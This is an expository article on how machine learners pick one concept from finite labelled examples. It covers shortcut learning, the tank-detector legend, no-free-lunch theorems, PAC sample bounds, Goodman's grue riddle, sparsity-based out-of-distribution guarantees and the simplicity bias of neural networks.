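# How machine learners acquire concepts from finite labelled examples

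## What does it mean for a machine to learn a concept?

Concept learning is the part of machine learning in which a program works out a general category from a limited number of examples. A person labels some photographs "bird" and others "not bird", the program adjusts itself until its answers match the labels, and it then sorts unlabelled photographs. Spam filters and programs that look for tumours in scans work this way. According to the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning's entry *Concept Learning*, the name came from psychology, where it first referred to the human ability to learn categories and recognise new members of them, which Bruner, Goodnow and Austin studied in *A Study of Thinking* (1956).

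The labels cover only a small number of cases, but the program has to classify all of them. It is easy to prove that many rules can agree with every label and disagree on other cases. So a program may match every label and still have learned a category its makers did not intend.

### Concepts, labels and hypotheses

In machine learning, a *concept* is a rule that assigns every possible input to a category, including inputs that no one will ever see. If *X* is the set of all possible inputs and there are two categories, a concept is a function *c*: *X* → {0, 1}. *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, gives the example of "bird", the function on animals that is true for birds and false for all other animals. This definition does not require the machine to understand birds. Two programs that give the same answer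 on every input have learned the same concept, even if they compute it differently.

In Mitchell's working example, a man called Aldo enjoys his water sport on some days but not others. Six attributes describe a day: sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water and forecast. The sky has three possible values and the rest have two each, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96 possible days. The *training set*, meaning the labelled inputs, contains four of these days. Aldo enjoyed his sport on the three that were warm and sunny, but not on the one that was cold and rainy.

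A learner's *hypothesis class* is the set of concepts it can express. The designer fixes that set by choosing how the program represents rules. For each attribute, a rule in Mitchell's program can require a particular value, accept any value, or accept none, which gives the program 973 distinct concepts. These include "sunny with a strong wind" but not "sunny or cloudy", which the program could not learn from any number of examples.

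A concept *fits* if it agrees with every label in the training set. "Sunny" and "warm" both fit Aldo's four days, but they give different answers on a cold, sunny day, which the training set does not contain. An input on which two fitting concepts disagree is a *distinguishing input*. The *intended concept* is the one that the people who supplied the labels had in mind, and the *learned concept* is the one the trained system applies.

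Mitchell points out that a learner's only information about the intended concept is its value on the training examples, so an algorithm can guarantee at most a fit to those examples. Anything further rests on what he calls the inductive learning hypothesis, the assumption that a rule which does well on a large enough training set will also do well on cases outside it.

### How a network comes to fit its labels

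Most learners today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the result through a fixed function. The cartoon network in *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) has 42 weights and 10 biases, while large models have many billions.

Training usually starts from small random weights. The training program feeds a batch of examples through the network and computes a *loss*, a single number that measures how far the outputs lie from the labels. For a given batch the loss depends only on the weights and biases, so calculus can supply its gradient, which states for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all of these slopes in one sweep from the output layer back to the input. The program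 then moves every weight a small step downhill,

*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*),

where *w* stands for all the weights and biases together, *L* is the loss and *η* sets the size of the step. Then it takes the next batch. One pass through the whole training set is an *epoch*. Training often takes many epochs, and the loss generally falls from one to the next, with some fluctuation early on, as *PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who do not program, explains. The process ends when the loss is low enough. The intended concept appears nowhere in this procedure. Only the labels enter it, and any setting of the weights with a low loss counts as a success.

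Training on labels that people supply is *supervised learning*. In *self-supervised learning*, the targets come from the data itself. For example, the training program hides a word in a sentence and the network predicts the word, or it rotates a picture and the network predicts the angle. *A Survey on Self-supervised Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Text-Image Analysis* (2025) lists both tasks. Language models get most of their training from predicting text, and a shorter supervised stage often follows. People still influence what a self-supervised system learns, because they choose the data and the prediction task. *Position* (2026), a paper on visual learning, counts both choices as human supervision.

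In *reinforcement learning*, an agent, meaning a program that takes actions, learns from a numerical reward for the results of its actions rather than from right answers. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more frequent. A chess program might get 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with no one marking individual moves as good or bad.

### Three ways training can turn out

A program could match its training set by memorising it. To guard against this, practitioners set aside some of the labelled data before training and use it only afterwards, as a *held-out test set*. The usual score is *accuracy*, the share of answers that are correct. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 40 correct answers out of 50 give an accuracy of 80%. A random shuffle decides which examples go into each set, so the training and test sets come from the same source, and the test inputs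 are called *in distribution*. Inputs from a different source, such as another hospital's scanner, are *out of distribution*.

Machine learning relies heavily on held-out scores. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes splitting data into training and test sets as the one simple trick the field depends on. Model builders may do what they like with the training set, and their models compete on the test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats such tests as the dominant way of evaluating models.

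A small experiment shows what the score can fail to measure. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right.

The network fitted its labels and easily sorted new pictures from the same source, but it did no better than random guessing on pictures in which position no longer went with category. It had learned to use the shape's position and ignore the shape itself. Training could have gone wrong in two other ways. The network could have failed to fit its labels, as it would if it answered "star" whenever it found a white pixel, because moons have white pixels too. It could also have fitted the training pictures but done badly on held-out ones, which is called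 *overfitting*, as it would if it had stored the training pictures one by one.

Position here is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in training but is not part of the intended concept. It was not the only one on offer. The moons were smaller than the stars, so a rule that counts white pixels would also have passed. Five possible rules compare like this:

| Rule for "star" | Training pictures | Held-out pictures | Shapes in new positions | Shapes in new sizes |
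|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Match with a stored training picture | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Position | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| Number of white pixels | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |

Ordinary testing exposes the rules in the top two rows but cannot separate the other three. A larger held-out set would not help, because the same process placed the stars in the same two corners of the training and test pictures, so no test picture can distinguish these rules. The most important cases for this subject are those in which a system fits its labels and passes its held-out test but has learned a concept other than the intended one.

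It would be a little unfair to call the position rule a mistake because, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, no network could have inferred from the training pictures that people wanted it to classify by shape. People do so because they already prefer shape. A network's design also favours some rules over others. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole picture, could not have learned the position rule.

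### The tank detector

The best-known illustration is an old story about the US Army. In the version that Jeff Kaufman repeats in *Detecting Tanks* (2015), researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They had 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and tested it on the rest. It got every one right. In the Pentagon's own tests, however, the network did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognize the weather rather than the tanks.

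The held-out photographs could not expose the problem, since they shared the weather of the training photographs. The researchers needed a photograph of a tank in sunshine or an empty wood under cloud. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992), in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, told the story to make a point about the word "generalise". They wrote that when a network gives an unexpected answer, one can say that it has failed to generalise, but one can equally well say that it was using a different definition of the category all along and that the new case revealed the difference. The second description is more useful because it makes us look at the rule the network was using before anything went wrong.

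The story is almost certainly false. The essayist Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions going back to 1992 and found no primary source for any of them. The versions contradict one another on nearly everything. They are set in the 1960s, the 1980s or the Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. The network picks up on cloud, shadow, the time of day, or a difference in how a laboratory developed two rolls of film. The versions even disagree about whether the tanks were photographed in sun or cloud, and the Dreyfuses put them in sunshine. Dreyfus and Dreyfus did introduce the story as a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus printed nearly the same passage that year in *What Computers Still Can't Do* without the word, as Kaufman noticed. Kaufman also thought it significant that none of the many people who would have worked on such a project had ever come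 forward to set the record straight. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists the story, under the title "Image Classification of Battle Tanks".

The tank story most likely began with a question from an audience member. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had used the story, and said that it came from him. About half a century earlier, Fredkin had been at a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker showed how a random net could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, and suggested that the net had merely learned to tell bright from dim. He did not say that anyone checked. According to Gwern's reconstruction, people retelling the story turned his suggestion into a finding and later added the failed Pentagon test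 to give it an ending.

Gwern also suggests that the talk may have presented work by Kanal and Randall. Their 1964 paper, *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, reported a two-level statistical classifier they had built at the Philco Corporation to find targets in aerial photographs. If this was the work Fredkin questioned, the legend is unfair to them. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked so well that the Army agency paying for it made the final reports classified, and an earlier report on the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the images. But the identification is a guess based on the subject, the rough date and the number of photographs, and Fredkin was writing from memory after fifty years.

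Gwern wants people to stop telling the story. He thinks a modern image network is unlikely to learn to classify pictures by overall brightness, partly because developers routinely brighten, darken and crop their training pictures, and he argues that people can learn more from real cases. One case he reproduces is from the machine learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, whose students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels behind its answers showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich advised randomising the order of the work, even if researchers don't know what they are controlling for.

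## Why do finite labels not single out one concept?

Geirhos and colleagues designed their star-and-moon pictures so that position, size and shape all agreed with the labels. But even without such a design, more than one concept fits the labels whenever at least one possible input has no label. In a small case, these concepts are easy to count.

### Counting the concepts that fit

If four yes/no attributes describe every input, there are 2⁴ = 16 possible inputs. A concept assigns yes or no to each input, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible concepts. Labels for ten of the inputs leave the other six unconstrained, so 2⁶ = 64 concepts fit the labels.

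A majority vote among the 64 fitting concepts cannot settle any unlabelled input, because the vote is always a tie. For any such input, each fitting concept that labels it yes can be paired with one that labels it no and agrees on the other fifteen inputs, so the count is 32 to 32. An eleventh label would leave 32 concepts, which would split 16 to 16 on each of the five inputs still unlabelled, and the tie on each would remain until that input was labelled.

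Tom Mitchell, whose textbook supplied the example of Aldo and his water sport, uses *version space* to mean the set of concepts that the learner can express and that fit the labels. Mitchell's program can express only conjunctions, which are lists of requirements that must all hold. The three good days had only sun, warmth and a strong wind in common, so a rule that fits them can require nothing else. The wind was also strong on the bad day, so the rule must require sun or warmth to exclude that day. Aldo's version space therefore contains only six rules: "sunny", "warm", "sunny and warm", and each of these with "strong wind" added.

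The six rules agree on 36 of the 92 unlabelled days. They all accept any day that is sunny, warm and windy, and they all reject any day that is cold and not sunny. They disagree on the other 56. For example, three rules accept a warm, sunny day with a light wind, and three reject it.

The agreement comes from the limits of the program's language. "Sunny or cloudy", which the program cannot express, also fits Aldo's four days but accepts a cold, cloudy day that all six rules reject. Mitchell considered a program that could express every concept on the 96 days. Four labels would then leave 2⁹² fitting concepts, with half accepting and half rejecting each unlabelled day, just as with the 64 concepts. He concluded that a learner with no prior assumptions about the intended concept has no rational basis for classifying unseen cases. Lecture notes by Riddle (1999) present this conclusion and explain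 that Mitchell's program could go beyond its examples because it assumed the answer was a conjunction.

A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it choose one fitting concept over another. Mitchell's program has one because its hypothesis class excludes most concepts. A learner that can express every concept can also have one, if its procedure reaches some fitting concepts before others. A learner without an inductive bias could only guess, so "bias" is not a criticism here.

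### The no-free-lunch theorem

A cleverer way of processing the labels does not solve the problem. David Wolpert published a proof in 1992, Schaffer followed in 1994, and the result became known as the *no-free-lunch theorem*. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone tastes six kinds and labels each tasty or not. Four concepts still fit these labels, because each of the two untasted kinds could be tasty or not. Whatever a learner predicts about those two kinds, both predictions are right under one of the four concepts, only one is right under two of them, and neither is right under the fourth.

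The same thing happens in the example with 16 inputs. Any set of answers to the six unlabelled inputs matches one of the 64 fitting concepts completely, misses one answer under 6 of them, two under 15, three under 20, four under 15, five under 6 and all six under the last. These numbers do not depend on what the answers are. In general, if every concept is equally likely to be the intended one, then for every learning algorithm

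average error on unlabelled inputs = 1/2.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes an odd consequence of this. Scientists often choose between learning algorithms by cross-validation, which means training each algorithm on part of the data, measuring its error on the rest, and keeping the one with the lowest error. Wolpert imagines a scientist who keeps the one with the highest error instead. Averaged over all intended concepts, the two methods perform equally well. Wolpert doesn't recommend the second method, and he admits that it is difficult to produce cases in which it does better.

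The conclusion that no learner can beat guessing depends on giving all 65,536 concepts the same probability. This amounts to tossing a fair coin for the label of each input separately, so ten labels carry no information about the other six. Rao and colleagues made this objection in 1995, in a passage that Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote, writing that equal weights define "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Wolpert replied that the user of an algorithm must show that the real distribution of problems favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald ask Wolpert in turn to justify equal weights, or any other probability distribution over learning problems. Their argument is the stronger one, but it does not by itself give the user a reason to trust any particular algorithm.

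*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) gives direct evidence that real labels do not behave like coin tosses. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. At most 1 string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself, so labels from coin tosses are hardly ever compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real image and tabular datasets to well below the size of a plain list. They argue that networks, like these labels, tend towards simplicity.

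Lattimore and Hutter, in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), replaced the equal weights with weights that favour concepts with short descriptions. Under these weights, some learners do better on average than others. Wolpert comments that work of this kind simply assumes a particular distribution over problems. He is correct, but the equal weights are also an assumption, and the compressed datasets are evidence against them.

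Sterkenburg and Grünwald also give a weaker theorem that involves no averaging. For every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some intended concept on which it does badly and another algorithm does well. The proof is simple, because the other algorithm can ignore the data and always output that concept. The theorem holds in the real world as well as in a random one, and it is enough to show that every learner has a bias that suits some problems and not others.

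### What a random sample can guarantee

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a hypothesis class that someone has chosen. It is reasonable to expect such an algorithm to do as well as possible within that class. Learning theory, which took shape in the 1980s, provides proven guarantees of this kind.

For a finite hypothesis class the guarantee works as follows. Draw *m* inputs independently at random from some source and label each one correctly. The *error* of a concept is the probability that it gives a wrong answer on a fresh input from that source. Let *ε* be the largest error one will put up with, *δ* the acceptable risk of an unlucky sample, and |*H*| the number of concepts in the class. If

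*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*,

then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every concept in the class that fits the sample has an error of at most *ε*.

The proof starts with a single concept whose error exceeds *ε*. It gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − *ε*, so its chance of fitting all *m* examples is below (1 − *ε*)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−*εm*). There are at most |*H*| such concepts, so the chance that any of them fits is at most |*H*| exp(−*εm*). The condition on *m* makes this at most *δ*.

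With *ε* = *δ* = 0.05 and inputs that have ten yes/no attributes, the formula gives 280 examples for conjunctions. For each attribute, a conjunction can require a yes, require a no, or ignore it, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 conjunctions. For the class of all 2¹⁰²⁴ concepts, the formula gives 14,256 examples, although only 1,024 different inputs exist.

| Yes/no attributes | Possible inputs | Examples needed for conjunctions | Examples needed for all concepts |
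|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 148 | 282 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 280 | 14,256 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 500 | about 14.5 million |

With four attributes, even the figure for conjunctions is useless because it exceeds the number of inputs. With twenty, 500 examples are enough for a space of more than a million inputs, entirely because the learner is restricted to conjunctions. The figures for all concepts are larger than necessary, since the formula gives a sufficient number of examples rather than the smallest. A better formula would still require too many, because some concept that fits the sample is wrong on every input the sample missed. With ten attributes and all 1,024 inputs equally likely, the guarantee requires a sample that covers about 95% of them, which leaves the learner little to generalise to.

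The guarantee holds even if the intended concept is not a conjunction. If no conjunction comes within 5% of the intended concept, then very probably none will fit 280 examples, and the failure to find one shows that the class was a bad choice. This also makes the guarantee compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, because if coin tosses had produced the labels, the chance of any conjunction fitting all 280 would be practically zero. Wolpert cautions that such bounds are probabilities over samples that might have been drawn, with the intended concept held fixed. Converting them into a probability of error on unlabelled inputs, given the sample in hand, requires an assumption about which concepts are likely.

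Many hypothesis classes are infinite, and for these ln|*H*| is no use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the usual remedy in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A class *shatters* a set of points if it contains a concept for every possible way of labelling them, and its *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters. Consider the concepts "between *a* and *b*" on a line of numbers. There are infinitely many, and they can label any two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. The VC dimension is 2. Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that a sample of size

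*m* = (*K* × VC dimension / *ε*) × ln(1/(*δε*)),

with *K* a fixed constant, gives the same kind of guarantee for infinite classes. When the VC dimension is infinite, there are sources for which no finite sample is enough. The VC dimension of a modern network is usually far too large for this formula to account for how well it does, so much of the explanation must lie in which fitting concepts training tends to reach.

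Aaronson also points out that the guarantee applies to a concept that fits the examples, but finding such a concept may be infeasible. For some natural classes of concepts, a fast way to find one would also break widely used codes such as RSA. The drawback he considers most serious is that the test inputs must come from the same source as the training inputs. He compares this to a student preparing for an exam with last year's problems.

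That condition matters more than any other for learned concepts. Suppose the intended concept is "attribute 1 is yes", and attribute 10 happens to be no in every input from the source. The conjunction "attribute 1 is yes and attribute 10 is no" then fits every example. Its error on inputs from that source is zero, so the guarantee holds, and further examples from the source would never remove it from the version space. But when attribute 10 is yes, the conjunction rejects every input it should accept. The position rule for stars and moons was in the same situation.

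### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman had found the same difficulty in ordinary reasoning in the 1940s. Two centuries earlier, David Hume had asked why anyone should expect past regularities to continue. Goodman asked which regularities we should expect to continue, since the past contains far too many. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, gives the standard definition of *grue*. Given some future date, an object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" thus have the same evidence behind them, but they make opposite predictions about the first emerald dug up after the date, which makes that emerald a distinguishing input.

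Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language. In English, "grue" seems more complex because its definition includes an arbitrary date. Let *bleen* be the reverse of grue, blue if observed before the date and otherwise green. For people who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the word that needs a date, because it means grue if observed before the date and bleen otherwise. Counting written assumptions cannot measure the simplicity of a whole theory either, because, as Scorzato shows, someone can gather all the assumptions of any theory, however contrived, into one new symbol Ξ and write the theory as Ξ = 0.

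Goodman also tried ruling out predicates that mention a particular time, or that people define in terms of other predicates, but "green" fails those tests too once someone defines it through "grue". According to Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Goodman ended rather pessimistically with *entrenchment*. People project "green" into the future because they have long done so, and this habit may be a historical accident. W. V. Quine answered in 1969 that evolution had shaped the habit, because animals that noticed green things left more descendants than animals that noticed grue things would have.

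Quine's answer gives people some reason to trust the similarities they notice, but much less reason to expect a machine to share them. Buckner cites 2019 experiments in which image networks relied on patterns that people cannot perceive but that predicted the labels of new natural photographs. He points out that Quine never showed that such features could not also be projectible.

Aaronson offered a partial reply from computer science. Someone whose language lacks "green" can define it once and then use it freely, so changing the vocabulary adds at most a fixed amount to the length of any description. That amount hardly matters in a large learning problem. He concedes that it could matter for the colour of emeralds, where the two hypotheses differ by only a few words. He treats why "green" suits the world better than "grue" as a question about the world. Scorzato proposes comparing theories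 only in terms of quantities that people can measure directly, with a single unbroken range of uncertainty, a requirement that Ξ fails. He says no solution has won wide acceptance in the seventy years since Goodman's book.

### The cat, the dog and the red pixel

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give the riddle a modern form. A network learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs and does extremely well on images from the training source. The top-left pixel is red in every training image, but nobody seriously expects the network to fail on a photograph in which that pixel is yellow. Yet the training labels also fit a concept that gives the correct answer when the pixel is red and the opposite answer when it is yellow. If *x* is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and *y* is 0 for a red pixel and 1 for a yellow one, this concept is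 *x* ⊕ *y*, which equals 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. A network can represent it almost as easily as *x*. The sample-size guarantees apply equally to both concepts, so something else must explain why *x* ⊕ *y* seems absurd.

In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson gives a practical reason for wanting theorems about such cases. A company will presumably release only models that behaved well in testing, but people need to know how a model will act on prompts unlike any it was trained on. Earlier theory offered little help. Ben-David and colleagues had proved that a concept transfers to new inputs if no concept in the class can tell the training inputs from the new ones. In the cat-and-dog case, a rule that looks at the top-left pixel can tell them apart perfectly, so the bound guarantees nothing.

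Aaronson and colleagues consider inputs with *n* features and call a concept *k-sparse* if it depends on at most *k* of them. In their model of Goodman's riddle, the features are the time and the kind of stone (emerald or sapphire), and the task is to say whether the stone is green or blue. The ordinary concept depends only on the kind of stone, but the grue concept also depends on the time, so a learner restricted to 1-sparse concepts cannot choose it.

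Their theorem assumes that the intended concept *f* is *k*-sparse. Suppose the learner sees

*m* ≥ *C* × (*d* + *k* log *n*)/*ε* × log(1/(*δε*))

examples, where *d* is the VC dimension of the rules available once one has fixed which *k* features to use, and *C* is a constant. Then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every *k*-sparse concept *h* that fits the examples has an error of at most *ε*, both on the training source and on any new source in which the features that *f* or *h* uses have the same joint distribution as before. All other features may change in any way at all. The term *k* log *n* is the price of not knowing in advance which features matter. It is a low price, since going from a thousand features to a million only doubles it.

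Whether *h* and *f* disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features are distributed in the new source as they were in training, *h* and *f* are exactly as likely to disagree as they were in training, where the older bound of Blumer and colleagues already keeps the probability of disagreement below *ε*. A further theorem allows some combinations of the relevant features to be more common in the new source than in training, but it requires more examples.

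A learned concept can fail on a new source even when the features of the intended concept match those in training. Suppose the intended concept *f* is *x*₁, and *x*₂ is 0 throughout training. The concept *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂ fits every training example, but if *x*₂ is always 1 in the new source, it is wrong every time, even though *x*₁ behaves exactly as before. The condition therefore has to include every feature the learned concept uses, so the range of safe inputs differs from one fitting concept to another. Applying the theorem to a trained network requires knowing which features the network relies on.

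The word "joint" matters too, because most shortcuts involve features whose relationship changes while their individual distributions stay the same. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ always agree in training but vary independently afterwards, with each still equal to 1 half the time. A learner that settled on *x*₂ will fall from a perfect score to chance.

A preference for sparse concepts does not always favour the intended one. In the star-and-moon pictures, a position rule that checks for white pixels in the top-right and bottom-left quarters needs only half of the picture, while a rule that recognises shapes anywhere needs all of it. If sparsity means using few pixels, it favours the position rule. The theorem remains true in that case, but its condition no longer holds once the shapes move.

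Aaronson and colleagues also tried sparsity on census data from 2024. They trained a simple statistical model to predict whether people in California earned more than $50,000 a year, then tested it on people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, only 287 of which came from the features normally used for this task. A penalty on the model's weights controlled how many columns it used. Models using about 102 and about 702 columns scored nearly the same on held-out Californians, at 87.5% and 87.6%. On Texans, the model using about 102 columns scored 86.8%, while the one using about 702 scored 77.3%.

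The models with more columns used features whose distributions differed more between the states, as one would expect from the theorem. Aaronson and colleagues treat this only as an association, since they compared the columns one at a time and the theorem concerns their joint distribution. The number of columns also cannot fully explain the drop in the Texas score. Near the end of the experiment, further relaxing the penalty lowered that score from 79.0% to 77.3%, while the number of columns rose only from about 701 to 702. Relaxing the penalty also lets the weights grow, which may account for part of the decline.

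Whether this answers Goodman depends on where the features come from. Aaronson and colleagues assume that a learner always perceives the world through distinguished features, such as separate channels for sight and sound. A follower of Goodman can reject that assumption. If people record the colours of stones as "grue" and "bleen", then "emeralds are grue" depends only on the kind of stone, while "emeralds are green" also depends on the time. Preferring the sparser hypothesis then means choosing the wrong one.

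Aaronson and colleagues address a milder version of the worry. The first layer of a network often mixes its inputs, so a concept that depended on one input may come to depend on many of the mixed values. They therefore prove a second form of the theorem for concepts that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs, whatever the weights, so rotating the axes makes no difference. This form needs more examples. For the classes they analyse, the number grows in proportion to *n* rather than to its logarithm. It still does not cover grue, since no weighted sum of the time and the kind of stone reverses its result on a particular date.

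Assuming that features are given is more reasonable for a machine than for a philosopher. A camera's designers chose to have it record brightness and colour at each point, and the people who label its pictures use words like "green". With these features, the flipped cat-and-dog classifier is at a disadvantage because it needs one more pixel than the ordinary classifier. But "cat" is still not a sparse concept, because almost every pixel matters a little to whether a picture shows a cat, and hardly any matters much by itself. For sparsity to favour the concept people have in mind, the learner would first need features closer to ears and whiskers than to pixels, and the theorem takes such features as given.

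## Which fitting concept does a neural network prefer?

A learner that can express only conjunctions generalises because few conjunctions fit its examples. Neural networks generalise without this restriction. In 2017 Zhang, Bengio and colleagues took a standard set of labelled images and replaced the labels with random ones, so that there was no concept to learn. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn recount in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (2026) that popular image networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly, but did badly on new images. When trained on the real labels, the same networks fitted the training images and also did well on new ones.

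A network that fits random labels can evidently express almost any labelling of its training pictures. Its hypothesis class must then include very many concepts that fit the real labels but fail on new pictures. The sample-size guarantees don't help with a class that large. Training can't be limited to a small part of the class either, because then it could not have fitted the random labels. Zhang and colleagues also switched off three common forms of *regularisation*, additions to training that discourage complicated solutions, and test accuracy fell only slightly. The remaining explanation for the network's accuracy on new pictures is its inductive bias, so training must reach some fitting concepts much more readily than others.

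### Prior and likelihood

Bayes's rule is a convenient way to describe such a preference. Each concept *h* starts with a *prior* probability, which expresses how plausible it is before any examples arrive. Its *likelihood* is the probability of getting these particular examples if *h* were the intended concept. The *posterior*, its probability after the examples, is proportional to the product of the two:

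*P*(*h* | examples) ∝ *P*(*h*) × *P*(examples | *h*).

Suppose a teacher has in mind a set of whole numbers from 1 to 100 and draws 16, 8, 2 and 64 from it at random, with replacement. Both "even numbers" and "powers of two" fit. There are fifty even numbers and six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) in the range, so each draw had a probability of 1/50 under the first concept and 1/6 under the second. The likelihoods therefore favour "powers of two" by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. A learner who initially thought "even numbers" a hundred times more plausible should still end up preferring "powers of two" by about 48 to 1.

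Among concepts that fit the examples, though, smaller ones have higher likelihood even if they are arbitrary. The set {2, 8, 16, 64} has four members and "powers of two" has six, so the set's likelihood is (6/4)⁴, or about five, times as high. This learner avoids memorising its examples only if its prior gives little weight to arbitrary lists.

A similar effect appears when statisticians compare whole models. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so it gives less to the one that occurred. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes this as an Occam's razor built into Bayesian comparison, so the prior doesn't need to penalise complicated models as well.

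Small concepts lose their advantage if the teacher only labels numbers that someone else has picked. Suppose that person asks about 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the teacher says yes each time. Those four answers were certain under both "powers of two" and "even numbers". Every concept that fits the labels has a likelihood of 1 and every other concept has a likelihood of 0, so only the prior decides among those that fit. Labels for a hundred more powers of two would not distinguish "powers of two" from "even numbers", but the label for 10 would. Training an image classifier resembles this case because the network learns to label pictures that people have already chosen, so a category's size does not affect its likelihood.

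### Measuring a network's prior

Before training, a network's weights are random, but it already computes some function. The probability that random weights produce a particular function *f* is the network's prior for *f*, written *P*(*f*). *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measures this prior in a case small enough to examine closely.

Their inputs had seven yes/no attributes, which makes 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible concepts. They used a fully connected network, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. It had ten layers of 40 units and could express all of these concepts. They set its weights at random 100 million times and each time recorded its answers to all 128 inputs as a string of zeros and ones. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so they estimated it for each string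 with a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens a string by exploiting its repetitions.

Simple functions turned up far more often than complex ones. The pattern follows a bound,

*P*(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*aK*(*f*)),

where *K*(*f*) is the estimated complexity, *a* is a positive constant, and the sign ≲ leaves room for a constant factor. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest prior a function can have. The bound is only a ceiling, so a simple function can still be rare, but a complex one cannot be common. Tossing coins to write a computer program gives a rough idea of why. The chance of hitting on a particular program of *K* bits is 2^(−*K*), so outputs that have short programs come up often. Networks are not coin-toss programs, but their functions show the same scaling.

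This *simplicity bias* has to compete with the sheer number of complex functions, which grows roughly as 2^*K*. If functions lie near the ceiling, the total prior of all those with complexity *K* is about

2^*K* × 2^(−*aK*) = 2^((1−*a*)*K*).

When *a* = 1, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. When *a* = 0.9, the preference for each simple function is only slightly weaker, but every additional hundred bits of complexity multiplies the total by about a thousand, so nearly all random networks compute something complicated.

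Earlier studies had found the bias but could not change it much, so some other property of networks might have been responsible for their success. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias by giving the units an S-shaped response function, tanh, and raising the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8. Large weights put such a network in a *chaotic* regime, in which successive layers amplify small differences between inputs. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complex ones. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), puts *a* at 1 for the ordinary regime and below 1 for the chaotic one.

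They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 inputs, which left 2⁶⁴ fitting concepts, and tested them on the other 64. When the intended concept was simple, the network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors. It usually learned a concept simpler than the intended one, while the other network usually learned a more complex one. Both did badly when the intended concept was very complex. A learner that chose uniformly at random among the 2⁶⁴ fitting concepts did no better than chance, as expected from the no-free-lunch arguments.

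Another experiment, by Mingard and colleagues, addresses the puzzle of the random labels. They discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity and gradually raised that limit. Once the limit passed the complexity of the intended concept, the uniform learner's errors rose steadily, because it could choose from more and more bad concepts that fit the examples. The strongly biased network's errors hardly changed. A hypothesis class can therefore be enlarged enormously without harm, provided the learner almost never picks the added concepts.

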